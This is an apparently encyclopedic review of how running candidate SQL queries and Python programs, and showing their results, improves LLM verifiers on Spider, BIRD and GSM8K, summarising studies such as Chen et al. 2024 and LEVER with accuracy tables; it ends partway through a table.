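# Using execution results and other environment feedback to improve LLM verifiers for text-to-SQL and mathematical reasoning

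## What a verifier does and what running a candidate can tell it

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard query language for relational databases, so that people who cannot write SQL can query them. In program-based mathematical reasoning, a language model similarly translates a word problem into a short program, usually in Python, whose output is the answer. When a model makes several attempts at the same question, some are often right and others wrong. A verifier is a model that scores how likely each attempt is to be correct, so that a system can return the best one. Because the attempts are code, a computer can run them first and give the verifier both the code and the result. Most research on how much this helps dates from 2023 onwards.

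### One question of each kind

The experiment prompts in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) include a question about how many different countries the swimmers in a table are from. The correct query, `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT nationality) FROM swimmer;`, counts each country once and returns 7. The incorrect query, `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM swimmer;`, returns an error, apparently because the table has no `country` column (the working query uses `nationality`). With the right column name, the query would run but still be wrong, because it would list the countries instead of counting them.

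In their mathematical example, James takes two 375 mg Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the problem is to find how many milligrams he takes in a day. The correct program multiplies 2 by 375, calculates that there are four doses in 24 hours, and outputs 3,000. The incorrect program treats two tablets as the whole day's supply, divides them over six hours, and outputs 125. Both programs run, but the second output looks odd because 125 mg is only a third of one tablet.

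Researchers began having language models write programs to solve math problems because the models were poor at arithmetic. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write Python and left the calculation to the interpreter. Codex, an OpenAI code model of the time, solved 72.0% of grade-school math problems this way, compared with 65.6% when it reasoned in prose. When they replaced one number in each problem with a much larger one, accuracy fell to 23.1% with prose reasoning but only to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the prose reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the plan. An interpreter removes such arithmetic errors. The remaining errors are more often misreadings of the problem, as with the tablets, and a program based on a misreading usually runs without error.

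### Generator, candidates and verifier

The model that writes the attempts is the generator, and each query or program it proposes is a candidate. Chen and colleagues drew five candidates per question from CodeLlama-13B, an open model for code. They gave the verifier the question and one candidate, and asked whether the SQL was correct given the question. The verifier had to reply with a single token (a word or piece of a word). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of "Yes" served as the candidate's score. OpenAI's models returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so if these included "No" but not "Yes", the score was one minus the probability of "No". Each SQL prompt began with a solved pair, such as the two swimmer queries marked "Yes" and "No". Chen and colleagues, like some others, call the verifier a discriminator.

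The simplest way to use such scores is re-ranking, also called best-of-N, which samples several complete candidates, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Neither scoring nor re-ranking is verification in the sense of a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. *LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction and uses "verification" to mean a judgment about whether a program does what its author intended.

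Verifiers can work without running anything. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 prose solutions to each training problem, marked each as correct if it ended in the right number, and trained a verifier to predict the mark. Using the verifier to re-rank candidates gave roughly the same boost as making the generator 30 times larger. Two weaknesses of this method also matter when code is involved. First, it marked training solutions as correct even if they reached the right number through bad reasoning. Second, performance rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to a growing risk of finding solutions that the verifier wrongly rates highly.

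### What a run reveals, and what only the answer key reveals

Running a candidate shows whether it executes without an error and, if it does, what it returns. An executability check gives any candidate that fails the lowest possible score, regardless of the verifier's score. The verifier's prompt can also include the execution result. Chen and colleagues added the first five rows of the table that a query returned, or the value that a program computed, and wrote ERROR where the run had failed. Anyone with access to the database or a Python interpreter can observe whether a candidate runs and what it returns, even for a question that nobody has answered before.

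Oracle feedback, by contrast, compares the returned value with the known answer, so it needs an answer key. Benchmarks have one, which for SQL is usually a human-written reference query whose result counts as correct. Oracle feedback can also be graded. To simulate verifiers of varying quality, Chen and colleagues built a version that scores the overlap between the cells of the two result tables. If a candidate returns six cells, the reference query returns eight, and three match, the score is the harmonic mean of 3/6 (the matching share of the candidate's cells) and 3/8 (the matching share of the reference's cells), or 0.43. Deployed systems cannot compute oracle feedback because new questions have no reference query.

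Oracle feedback is legitimate for training and evaluation. Cobbe and colleagues needed known answers to label their training solutions, and measuring accuracy on a benchmark requires known answers too. Using the answer key to choose or revise a candidate at test time is a problem, because the reported gain then relies on information that a user would not have.

In mathematics, the phrase "answer check" is ambiguous about this difference. It can mean that the verifier receives the number a program computed, 125 in the case of the tablets, and judges whether it makes sense. It can also mean that a script compares 125 with the stored answer of 3,000 and rejects it. The first check works on any problem, while the second works only when someone has already solved the problem. When a paper credits its gains to checking answers, it is worth finding out which check it used.

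### The benchmarks

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is one of three benchmarks that recur in this research. It has 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 subject areas, and the test databases do not appear in the training data. Eleven students wrote the questions and queries, leaving out vague questions and ones that need outside knowledge.

BIRD is closer to real-world database use. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which pairs 12,751 questions with queries over 95 databases totaling 33.4 GB. The data are messy (for instance, salaries are stored as text with a currency sign), and many questions need a supplied hint about what the values mean. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 54.89% of the test questions correctly, compared with 92.96% for people. Google's Gemini-SQL2 has since reached 80.04%, according to The Decoder's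 *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

Cobbe and colleagues created GSM8K, the mathematical benchmark, which has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. It was hard in 2021. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the field has since set it aside as saturated and attributed the remaining errors to faulty labels, although some of them are real model failures.

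Faulty labels are a much larger problem for SQL. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development data, and found errors in 52.8% of them. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. After they corrected 100 questions from the full development set, the measured accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. So the "known answer" used for oracle feedback is sometimes wrong, and small differences between methods on the uncorrected BIRD data are weak evidence that one method is better.

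### Measuring a verifier on five candidates

The measures in this literature are easy to confuse, so the table extends the swimmer example to show how they differ on a single batch of candidates. The scores and the three extra queries are invented for illustration, as is the assumption that the database table holds ten swimmers, each with a nationality on record.

| | Candidate | Returns | Correct? | Verifier's score |
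|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT nationality) FROM swimmer` | 7 | yes | 0.70 |
| B | `SELECT COUNT(nationality) FROM swimmer` | 10 | no | 0.80 |
| C | `SELECT DISTINCT nationality FROM swimmer` | seven names | no | 0.55 |
| D | `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM swimmer` | error | no | 0.75 |
| E | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT DISTINCT nationality FROM swimmer)` | 7 | yes | 0.65 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct candidate has the higher score. Two correct and three wrong candidates make six pairs. The correct candidates, A and E, both score higher than C but lower than B and D, so pairwise accuracy is two out of six, or 33%. An executability check would cut D's score to zero and raise pairwise accuracy to four out of six, or 67%.

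Hit@1 is the share of batches in which the top-scoring candidate is correct. This batch is a miss both before and after the executability check, because B is incorrect and scores highest each time. The user therefore still gets the wrong number, even though the check doubles pairwise accuracy.

Execution accuracy measures the final output of a complete system. Over N questions it is (1/N) Σ 1[Vₙ = V̂ₙ], where Vₙ is the result of the reference query for question n, V̂ₙ is the result of the returned query, and the bracket is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Re-ranking would return B, whose result of 10 differs from the reference result of 7, so this question adds 0 to the sum. Hit@1 and execution accuracy should be equal for plain re-ranking over a fixed batch, but they differ when a system revises its candidates or searches for new ones during the process. The counterpart for mathematics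 is answer accuracy, which compares numbers.

Pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of N candidates is correct. Candidates A and E are correct, so this batch passes at N = 5. A verifier only selects among the candidates, so its accuracy can't exceed pass@N.

Pairwise accuracy also excludes batches in which every candidate is wrong, because they contain no correct-wrong pair. Hit@1 counts these batches as misses. In the evaluation data of Chen and colleagues, 300 BIRD questions yielded only 269 pairs, while 500 GSM8K questions yielded 1,238. So on a hard benchmark, a verifier can do well on pairs while most questions still end in a wrong answer.

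When Yu and colleagues introduced Spider, they pointed out that execution accuracy can accept a wrong query, because two queries with different meanings can return the same result. If all ten swimmers came from different countries, B would return the right number and count as correct.

### Running code before there were trained verifiers

Researchers used execution to catch bad queries before large language models existed. In *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018) used small neural networks that build a query piece by piece, keeping the most probable partial versions at each step. Parts of an SQL query can often run before the whole is finished, so their method ran these parts and dropped any version that broke the rules of SQL, raised an error when run (for example, by using a greater-than comparison on two pieces of text) or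 returned no results. The method required no retraining. With five versions kept at a time, it raised execution accuracy on WikiSQL, a benchmark of simple queries on single tables, from 71.9% to 78.3% for one model and from 78.4% to 83.8% for another.

The rule of dropping queries that return nothing assumes that every question has a non-empty answer, as Wang and colleagues stated. Later systems adopted the rule, including the one in *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (2019). The assumption is safer on a benchmark than with real users, who sometimes ask about things that turn out not to exist. Li and colleagues report that when a reference query for BIRD returned NULL, the experts checking it changed the question until the query returned a result.

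Once models could write whole queries in one go, a simpler procedure became common: sample complete candidates, run them, discard those that raise errors, and return the remaining candidate with the highest probability under the generator. Majority voting instead groups the remaining candidates by their results and picks one from the largest group.

*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) formalizes selection by agreement as MBR-Exec, short for minimum Bayes risk decoding with execution results. Each candidate's loss is the number of other candidates whose results differ from its own. A candidate that fails to run counts as different from every other, including others that also fail. The method returns the candidate with the smallest loss and breaks ties using the generator's probability. In the batch above, A and E each disagree with three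 others, while B, C and D each disagree with four, so the method returns A or E and gets the right answer, which the invented verifier did not. If three of the five candidates had made B's mistake, MBR-Exec would have returned 10.

With 25 samples from Codex, MBR-Exec reached 63.6% on Spider, against an average of 50.8% for single queries. However, picking the most probable query among those that ran did better than MBR-Exec at every sample size, which suggests that for SQL much of the benefit came from discarding queries that failed to run. Similarly, *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combined a filter for programs that run with a score that also includes how probable the original instruction is given the program. This combination often beat the minimum Bayes risk method. Agreement is still used, and *Query and Conquer* (2025) applies it to partial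 queries as well as complete ones, in a dialect of SQL whose successive steps can each run alone.

Shi and colleagues also measured the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, which is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the candidates could reach. With a reasonable number of samples, this share was well above the accuracy of the best specially trained systems of the day, but the rules for choosing were too crude to find the correct queries. Agreement compares results only with one another and ignores the question, so it cannot detect that a list of names does not answer "how many". Ni and colleagues replaced the rules with a trained verifier that takes the question, the program and its result together.

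## How much two simple observations raise accuracy on each task

To find out which part of the execution feedback helps, Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time. They scored candidates first without running them, then with the executability check, and then with the execution results in the verifier's prompt as well. The check produced most of the gain for SQL but made little difference for mathematics, where the gain was smaller and came mainly from showing the verifier the program's answer.

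### The pairs and the verifiers

The test used 400 questions from Spider's development set, 300 from BIRD's and 500 from GSM8K's. The SQL samples are harder than the full development sets because Chen and colleagues chose 100 questions from each difficulty level. BIRD's hardest level makes up 9.4% of its development set but a third of the BIRD sample.

CodeLlama-13B generated all the candidates. After removing duplicates, there were 1,221 queries for Spider, 1,291 for BIRD and 2,453 programs for GSM8K. Evaluation scripts labelled each one by comparing its result with the reference answer. Chen and colleagues paired candidates only within a question, because a system that has to return an answer only compares candidates for the same question. Pairing every correct candidate with every wrong one gave 409 pairs for Spider, 269 for BIRD and 1,238 for GSM8K.

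They tried six verifiers on these pairs: CodeLlama-7B, CodeLlama-13B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and versions of the two CodeLlama models fine-tuned (trained further) to judge SQL. Fine-tuning required wrong queries as well as right ones, so they used two-fold cross-validation, in which a model learns from one half of the training set and writes queries for the other half. They had no fine-tuned verifier for the mathematical test because GSM8K's training solutions are in prose, which left no reference programs to fine-tune on.

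The models without fine-tuning received solved examples before giving their one-token answer. For SQL, this was one pair from the training set, retrieved because its wording resembled that of the new question. For mathematics, the examples were always the same two problems, each with a right and a wrong program.

The verifier's SQL prompt left out the database schema (the list of tables and columns), although the generator's prompt included it. A verifier given only a question and a query can't reliably check whether the query's columns exist. Adding the schema might therefore have produced some of the accuracy gain that came from running the query.

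The table gives each verifier's pairwise accuracy and Hit@1 before any code ran, in percent.

| Verifier | Spider pairs | Spider Hit@1 | BIRD pairs | BIRD Hit@1 | GSM8K pairs | GSM8K Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 13.0 | 48.6 | 36.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 57.0 | 49.4 | 12.7 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B, fine-tuned | 62.4 | 59.5 | 52.4 | 14.3 | – | – |
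| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 16.0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 16.0 | 72.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 63.0 | 76.2 | 20.3 | 93.8 | 59.8 |

CodeLlama-13B did no better on pairs of BIRD queries than random guessing, which would get 50% right. Fine-tuning brought it to about the level of GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the best verifier on all three benchmarks, by a wide margin on mathematics.

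The scores were even less informative for judging single candidates. Chen and colleagues also had the verifiers classify each candidate as correct or wrong, and scored the results with macro F1, an average of how well a model identifies each of the two classes. All four CodeLlama verifiers got exactly 46.7 on BIRD, probably because they put every query in the same class. Their probabilities could still help rank two candidates, but not decide whether one query was good enough to show to a user.

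### The error analysis and the two additions

Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs of BIRD queries that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly. In 25 pairs, the query with the higher score could not run.

The executability check addresses this mistake by setting a candidate's score to 0 if the candidate fails to run. The verifier's prompt does not change.

The other addition changes the prompt to include the first five result rows or the program's answer. The instruction for SQL becomes "Is the SQL correct given the utterance and its result?", and the solved examples show their results too. Chen and colleagues also add results to the fine-tuned verifier's training data.

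Checking whether candidates run can't lower pairwise accuracy. A correct candidate must have run to return the right result, so it keeps its score (unless it is so slow that a time limit stops it). The wrong candidate keeps its score if it runs and drops to 0 if it doesn't. The gain is therefore the share of pairs in which the wrong candidate had scored higher but fails to run. Adding execution results to the prompt, however, can lower accuracy, because a new prompt can move any score in either direction.

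Chen and colleagues tested both additions on three verifiers. The first three numeric columns show the verifiers' pairwise accuracies in percent, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Verifier | Benchmark | Before | With check | With check and results | Errors removed by check | Remaining errors removed by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | Spider | 58.2 | 78.7 | 83.6 | 49% | 23% |
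| CodeLlama-13B | BIRD | 49.4 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 58% | 4% |
| CodeLlama-13B | GSM8K | 62.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Spider | 67.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | BIRD | 64.3 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 62% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | 72.1 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 4% | 12% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | Spider | 69.7 | 83.6 | 88.5 | 46% | 30% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | BIRD | 62.1 | 82.2 | 85.1 | 53% | 16% |

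The share of errors removed is (after − before) / (100 − before). It allows a fairer comparison than raw points, since a verifier that starts at 70% has less room to improve than one that starts at 50%. With CodeLlama-13B on BIRD, the verifier at first misjudged 50.6% of pairs, and the check reduced that by 29.4 points, or 58%. This is close to what the error analysis suggested, given that the analysis covered only 50 pairs.

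On SQL, the check was worth more than fine-tuning. Training raised CodeLlama-13B from 58.2% to 69.7% on Spider, while the check took the untrained model to 78.7%. The two also worked together, and the fine-tuned verifier with both additions ended within a few points of GPT-3.5-Turbo. (When used for re-ranking, it in fact gave more accurate final answers than GPT-3.5-Turbo did.)

### Why wrong SQL failed and wrong Python ran

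For every verifier, the check removed about half of the errors on SQL and about a twentieth on mathematics. This consistency gives a rough idea of how often wrong candidates failed to run, assuming that verifiers misjudge pairs with a failing candidate as often as they misjudge the rest. Under that assumption, the share of errors removed equals the share of pairs in which the wrong candidate failed, which is roughly 46–54% for Spider, 53–62% for BIRD and 4–6% for GSM8K.

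These figures are estimates, and the true shares are higher if the verifiers already tended to give failing candidates low scores. But the figures are similar for three quite different verifiers, as one would expect if none of them could detect from the text whether a query would run.

The tasks probably differ because an SQL query has to use the exact table and column names of an existing database, while a Python program for a word problem defines its own variables. A single wrong name stops the query from running, but the Python program usually runs even if the model has misread the problem.

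The mathematical prompts in Chen and colleagues include two wrong programs that return impossible answers. In one problem, there are 63 Easter eggs in a yard and Hannah finds twice as many as Helen. The program doubles 63 and returns 126 for Hannah, twice as many eggs as there were. In the other, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels, which cost $33 and $66. The program sets the price of the boots at $50, subtracts the $99 for the heels and returns a negative price, −49. Both programs pass an executability check, but a verifier that sees their answers has good reason to reject them.

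This is why the results mattered more than the check did on GSM8K. They accounted for 6.1 of the 8.4 points that CodeLlama-13B gained, and for 3.3 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4.4. The total gain was still much smaller than on SQL, presumably because most wrong answers look plausible. If the right price is $104 and a program returns $94, a verifier can't tell from the number alone that it's wrong.

SQL results can be just as uninformative. In one prompt, the question is which countries the singers over 20 come from, and the query returns the Netherlands, the United States and France. A query without the age condition could return an equally plausible list. The result would reveal a more obvious mistake, such as returning a list when the answer should be a number.

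How much of the gain is credited to the check and how much to the results also depends on the order in which Chen and colleagues added them. The results include the word ERROR for failed runs, so a verifier given only the results might have learned on its own to score failing queries lower. They did not test results without the check, so their figures measure how much the results add after the check has removed the failures. This is the relevant number in practice because any system that can show results can also apply the check.

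### How firm the numbers are

The smallest gain in the table is the 0.8 points that CodeLlama-13B got from seeing execution results on BIRD, which is two of the 269 pairs. Even if no other pair changed, two changes that are each as likely to help as to hurt would go in the same direction half the time. So there is no evidence here that CodeLlama-13B could use execution results on BIRD.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo and the fine-tuned verifier, the corresponding gain was 2.9 points, or about eight pairs. That gain would be fairly convincing if it came from eight improvements and no losses, but not if it came from 20 improvements and 12 losses. Chen and colleagues report only the net change. The gains from execution results on Spider are more solid, at about 20 of 409 pairs for each of the three verifiers. On GSM8K, the gains are about 75 and 41 of 1,238 pairs.

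All of these samples are effectively smaller than their pair counts suggest. A question with one correct and four wrong candidates contributes four pairs that share the same correct query, so a verifier that misreads that query can get all four wrong. The large gains from the check still hold, because the check only ever moves pairs in the right direction, but the size of the gain on other questions is uncertain.

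The high overall accuracies on SQL also make the pairs that the execution check can't decide look easier than they were. If the wrong query fails to run in 58% of BIRD pairs, as the estimate above suggests, the check gets all of those right without any judgment from the verifier. GPT-3.5-Turbo's final accuracy of 89.2% then means that it got about 74% of the other pairs right (77% if the wrong query fails in 53% of pairs, 72% if it fails in 62%). For CodeLlama-13B, whose final accuracy on BIRD is 79.6%, the same calculation gives about 51%, which is close to random guessing.

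The most important gap is that Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-4-Turbo with the observations, because of its cost. On SQL, GPT-3.5-Turbo with both observations (90.0% and 89.2%) beat GPT-4-Turbo without them (76.5% and 76.2%), so running the queries raised accuracy more than switching to the better model. On GSM8K, switching models helped more. GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% without running anything, against 76.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo with all the observations.

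The check would probably have helped GPT-4-Turbo on SQL too. If failing queries accounted for the same share of its errors as of the other verifiers' errors, it would have reached about 90% on BIRD. On GSM8K, the check would have added only a few tenths of a point. It is unclear whether seeing the answers would have corrected any of its remaining 6.2% of errors. These are the hardest cases for a strong model, and they may be the ones in which the wrong answer looks reasonable.

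### Newer generators leave the check less to do

The check's value depends on how often a generator's wrong candidates fail to run. CodeLlama-13B is an old and fairly weak model, and the evidence from 2026 suggests its failure rate was unusual by current standards.

In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write Python for math word problems in the style of GSM8K but with six-digit numbers. All 500 programs ran and 95.0% were correct, so checking whether the programs ran would have caught none of the 25 wrong ones.

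Liu and Ran also had models of different sizes solve the same problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics that can run calculations too. They gave the models one example in the prompt and did not fine-tune them. Calculating from their counts, 137 of the 369 wrong programs (37%) from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, failed to run. The figure was 15 of 163 (9%) for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2 of 29 (7%) for the 8-billion-parameter model. As models grow, nearly all the remaining errors are in programs that run.

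Text-to-SQL seems to be following the same trend. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions and kept the most common query. He measured how well various signals separate correct queries from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. This resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two queries usually answer different questions. Whether a query ran and returned rows had an AUROC of 0.500, exactly chance level.

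Differences in set-up may explain why this result appears to contradict the earlier one. GPT-4o-mini got 45.1% of these questions right, so it was a much stronger generator than CodeLlama-13B, though the question samples also differ. Picking the most frequent of eight queries probably also removes many failures before the test begins. And Richardson's signal counts an empty result as a failure, although an empty result is sometimes correct. These results suggest that the check is useful on raw samples from a weak generator but adds little once a system has a good generator and some other way of discarding outliers. It is still worth including in any system that already runs its queries, because it adds little computation.

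Richardson's LLM verifiers did better than chance without seeing execution results, with AUROCs of 0.724 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.770 for GPT-4o and 0.776 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.692 when given only the question and the query. Adding the schema barely changed its score (0.688), and adding BIRD's hint about what the values mean raised it to 0.724. If a schema mainly helps a verifier notice missing columns, it would be expected to add little here, because nearly all the queries run.

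Some current systems now use weaker warning signs, such as a query that runs but returns nothing. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested this sign on Spider with GPT-5.1, which could inspect the tables and run queries before it answered. A generator like this sees its own error messages and can fix the query, so an outside check afterwards finds little. Penalizing empty results raised the AUROC of their confidence score from 0.725 to 0.767. This gain was smaller than the effect size they had set as a criterion for success before collecting any Spider answers, and the data could not rule out chance.

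### Whether results still help newer verifiers

No one seems to have repeated the three-step comparison with current models on the same kind of pairs. The nearest equivalent for SQL, *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026), examines a verifier that a company used to approve queries over a table of telecom customers. Its input was the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. The queries had already been through a stage that compared the results of three models, so there can't have been many failures left to find.

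With everything in the prompt, gpt-5.4-mini agreed with human judgments on 234 queries at a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing the result rows lowered kappa by about 0.05, which is small for a sample with only 42 bad queries and about as modest as the gain from BIRD results in 2024. Removing the schema, which the 2024 verifiers never saw, lowered it by 0.20. The schema may have mattered more because the table stores its values in odd ways, with yes-or-no fields as text and data use in raw bytes.

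For gpt-4o-mini, the older model that the company had been using, removing the result rows raised kappa from 0.04 to 0.37. The model had been rejecting good queries because the rows contained unfamiliar but legitimate codes. Without the rows, it wrongly rejected 7% of good queries instead of 77%, but it also accepted 60% of bad ones instead of 14%. The sample exaggerates the harm from the rows, because Liu and colleagues drew it mainly from queries that this same model had flagged. On a random sample, the model's kappa with the rows was 0.42. Still, the observation made a verifier worse in this case, which never happened in the 2024 table.

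Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) report a more favourable finding in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*. They asked models to state their confidence in their own queries, and one version of the prompt included up to 1,000 distinct rows of the query result. They conclude that execution is a useful addition to other signals on both Spider and BIRD. Their models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, were mostly closer in age to those in the original experiment.

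*R³-SQL* (2026) reports two rankers trained to choose between BIRD queries, which picked the right one 78.86% and 76.85% of the time. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-3.5-Turbo's 89.2% in 2024, because the pairs are different and a large part of that 89.2% came from queries that could not run. A better comparison is probably GPT-3.5-Turbo's estimated 72% to 77% on pairs in which both queries ran.

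*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test in mathematics. The verifier, GPT-4o, compared two written solutions and could write and run code to check them. This feedback is more powerful than the output of a candidate program because the code can test individual steps. On 483 pairs from RewardMATH, a benchmark for judges of mathematical solutions, GPT-4o with a simple prompt asking for the better solution chose correctly 75.4% of the time without tools and 92.8% with them. By the formula above, the tools removed 71% of the errors.

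However, GPT-4o could achieve much of that gain without running anything. It reached 87.9% without tools when given a more detailed prompt, which among other things told it to work out its own solution first. Adding the tools to this prompt raised accuracy to 92.6%, removing 38% of the remaining errors. The tools also included web search for checking facts, which probably helped little with mathematics.

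The same system did poorly on a set of answer pairs that Findeis and colleagues built from the 116 GSM8K problems GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each pair contained GPT-4o's wrong answer and the reference solution. The system reached only about 56% accuracy with tools, less than the detailed prompt without tools. Turning on OpenAI's standard code interpreter and web search, without the extra steps that Findeis and colleagues had built around their tools, brought no notable improvement either. A model that misreads a problem when solving it is likely to misread it again when writing code to check the solution, and the code then confirms the wrong answer.

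## Training a verifier on execution results

Most of the verifiers described so far were general-purpose language models prompted to judge candidates. LEVER (Ni et al., 2023) instead trains a small, separate model on programs, their execution results, and labels for whether each result was right. Ni and colleagues also tried using the generator as its own verifier, with a few solved examples in the prompt, but this did worse than discarding the programs that failed to run and returning the most probable of the rest.

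### Building the training data

LEVER samples many programs from the generator for each training question, for example 20 on Spider and 50 on GSM8K. It removes duplicates, runs the remaining programs, and labels each one 1 if its result matches the reference result and 0 if it doesn't. If a dataset includes a reference program, LEVER adds it to the training data as a correct example.

This procedure needs the right answer to each training question but not a program that produces it. Ni and colleagues could therefore train a verifier for GSM8K, which has no reference programs, from the answers alone. On the SQL and Python datasets that do have reference programs, leaving those programs out of the training data lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

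The verifier's input is a single piece of text containing the question, the program and the result. For SQL, the result is the returned table written as a line of text. For GSM8K, it is the value of the variable `answer`. If the program failed, the result is the word ERROR followed by the reason, such as a time-out.

In one GSM8K example, Carly sends 200 job applications within her state and twice as many to other states. The program adds 200 and 400, returns 600, and is labeled "yes". A Spider example is harder because nothing in the result looks wrong. The question asks for the name, birth state and age of the heads of departments, ordered by age. The query returns five people aged 52 to 69 in the right order, but it is labeled "no", presumably because it joins a second table and so loses any head who isn't listed there.

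Training minimizes this loss for each question:

L(x, S) = −(1/|S|) Σ log P(vᵢ | x, yᵢ, zᵢ)

Here x is the question, S is the set of distinct candidates, yᵢ is a candidate, zᵢ is its result, vᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. If the verifier gives a correct candidate a 0.85 probability of being correct, the candidate adds −log 0.85, or about 0.16, to the sum. At 0.15, it would add about 1.90. Dividing the sum by the number of candidates keeps questions with many distinct programs from dominating training.

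The verifiers were versions of T5 and RoBERTa, two families of small language models, and had about 0.5% as many parameters as the generator. Larger verifiers helped only a little. On Spider, a 3-billion-parameter T5 reached 83.1%, compared with 82.0% for the much smaller T5-base, and the two performed equally well on WikiTableQuestions (questions about tables from Wikipedia).

### From probabilities to a choice

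LEVER does not simply return the candidate that the verifier rates highest. It multiplies the verifier's probability by the probability that the generator gave to the program, and then adds up these products over all the candidates with the same result:

R(x, y) = Σ P_LM(y′ | x) · P(v = 1 | x, y′, z′), summed over every y′ in S whose result z′ equals the result of y

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many students in a class are between 20 and 30 years old.

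| Query begins | Returns | Generation probability | Verification probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name` | a list of names | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| `SELECT COUNT(name)` | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| `SELECT COUNT(*)` | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| `SELECT student_num` | error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The generator gives its highest probability, 0.35, to the query that returns a list of names, which doesn't answer a "how many" question. The two counting queries both return 5, so their shared score is 0.27 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35, against 0.35 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05 for the list. LEVER therefore answers 5 and picks at random between the two queries that return it. Adding the scores doesn't change the answer here, because the first counting query alone scores 0.23, well above 0.05. Addition matters more when the generator has many ways to write a correct program and none of them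 is very probable on its own.

Python programs vary more in length than SQL queries, and each additional token lowers a program's probability. Ni and colleagues therefore divided the log-probability by the program's length for GSM8K and for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks.

### Gains over discarding failed programs

The main baseline is error pruning, which returns the most probable program that runs without error. Both methods can run the code, so LEVER's advantage must come from more than filtering out failures. The table gives execution accuracy in percent with Codex as the generator. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of error pruning's mistakes that LEVER removed.

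| Benchmark | Error pruning | LEVER | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 77.3 | 81.9 | 20% |
| WikiTableQuestions | 54.9 | 65.8 | 24% |
| GSM8K | 72.6 | 84.5 | 43% |
| MBPP | 60.2 | 68.9 | 22% |

All four results were the best published at the time. The MBPP baseline is a little weak, since Codex reached 62.0% by writing a single program and picking the most probable token at each step.

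Ni and colleagues repeated the test with two weaker open models, InCoder (6 billion parameters) and CodeGen (16 billion). LEVER raised InCoder's accuracy from 41.2% to 54.1% on Spider and from 4.4% to 11.9% on GSM8K. It raised CodeGen's from 37.7% to 51.0% on Spider and from 11.4% to 22.1% on GSM8K. These are large improvements, but InCoder's samples included a correct program for 48.0% of the GSM8K problems, and CodeGen's for 61.4%, so the verifier still failed to select a correct program for most of the problems where one was available.

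### How much of the gain comes from the results

A trained verifier might do well just by learning what wrong programs look like, so Ni and colleagues removed the execution results from the verifier's input to measure how much they contributed. The table compares the resulting loss in accuracy with LEVER's total gain over error pruning, both in percentage points.

| Generator | Benchmark | Total gain | Lost without results |
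|---|---|---|---|
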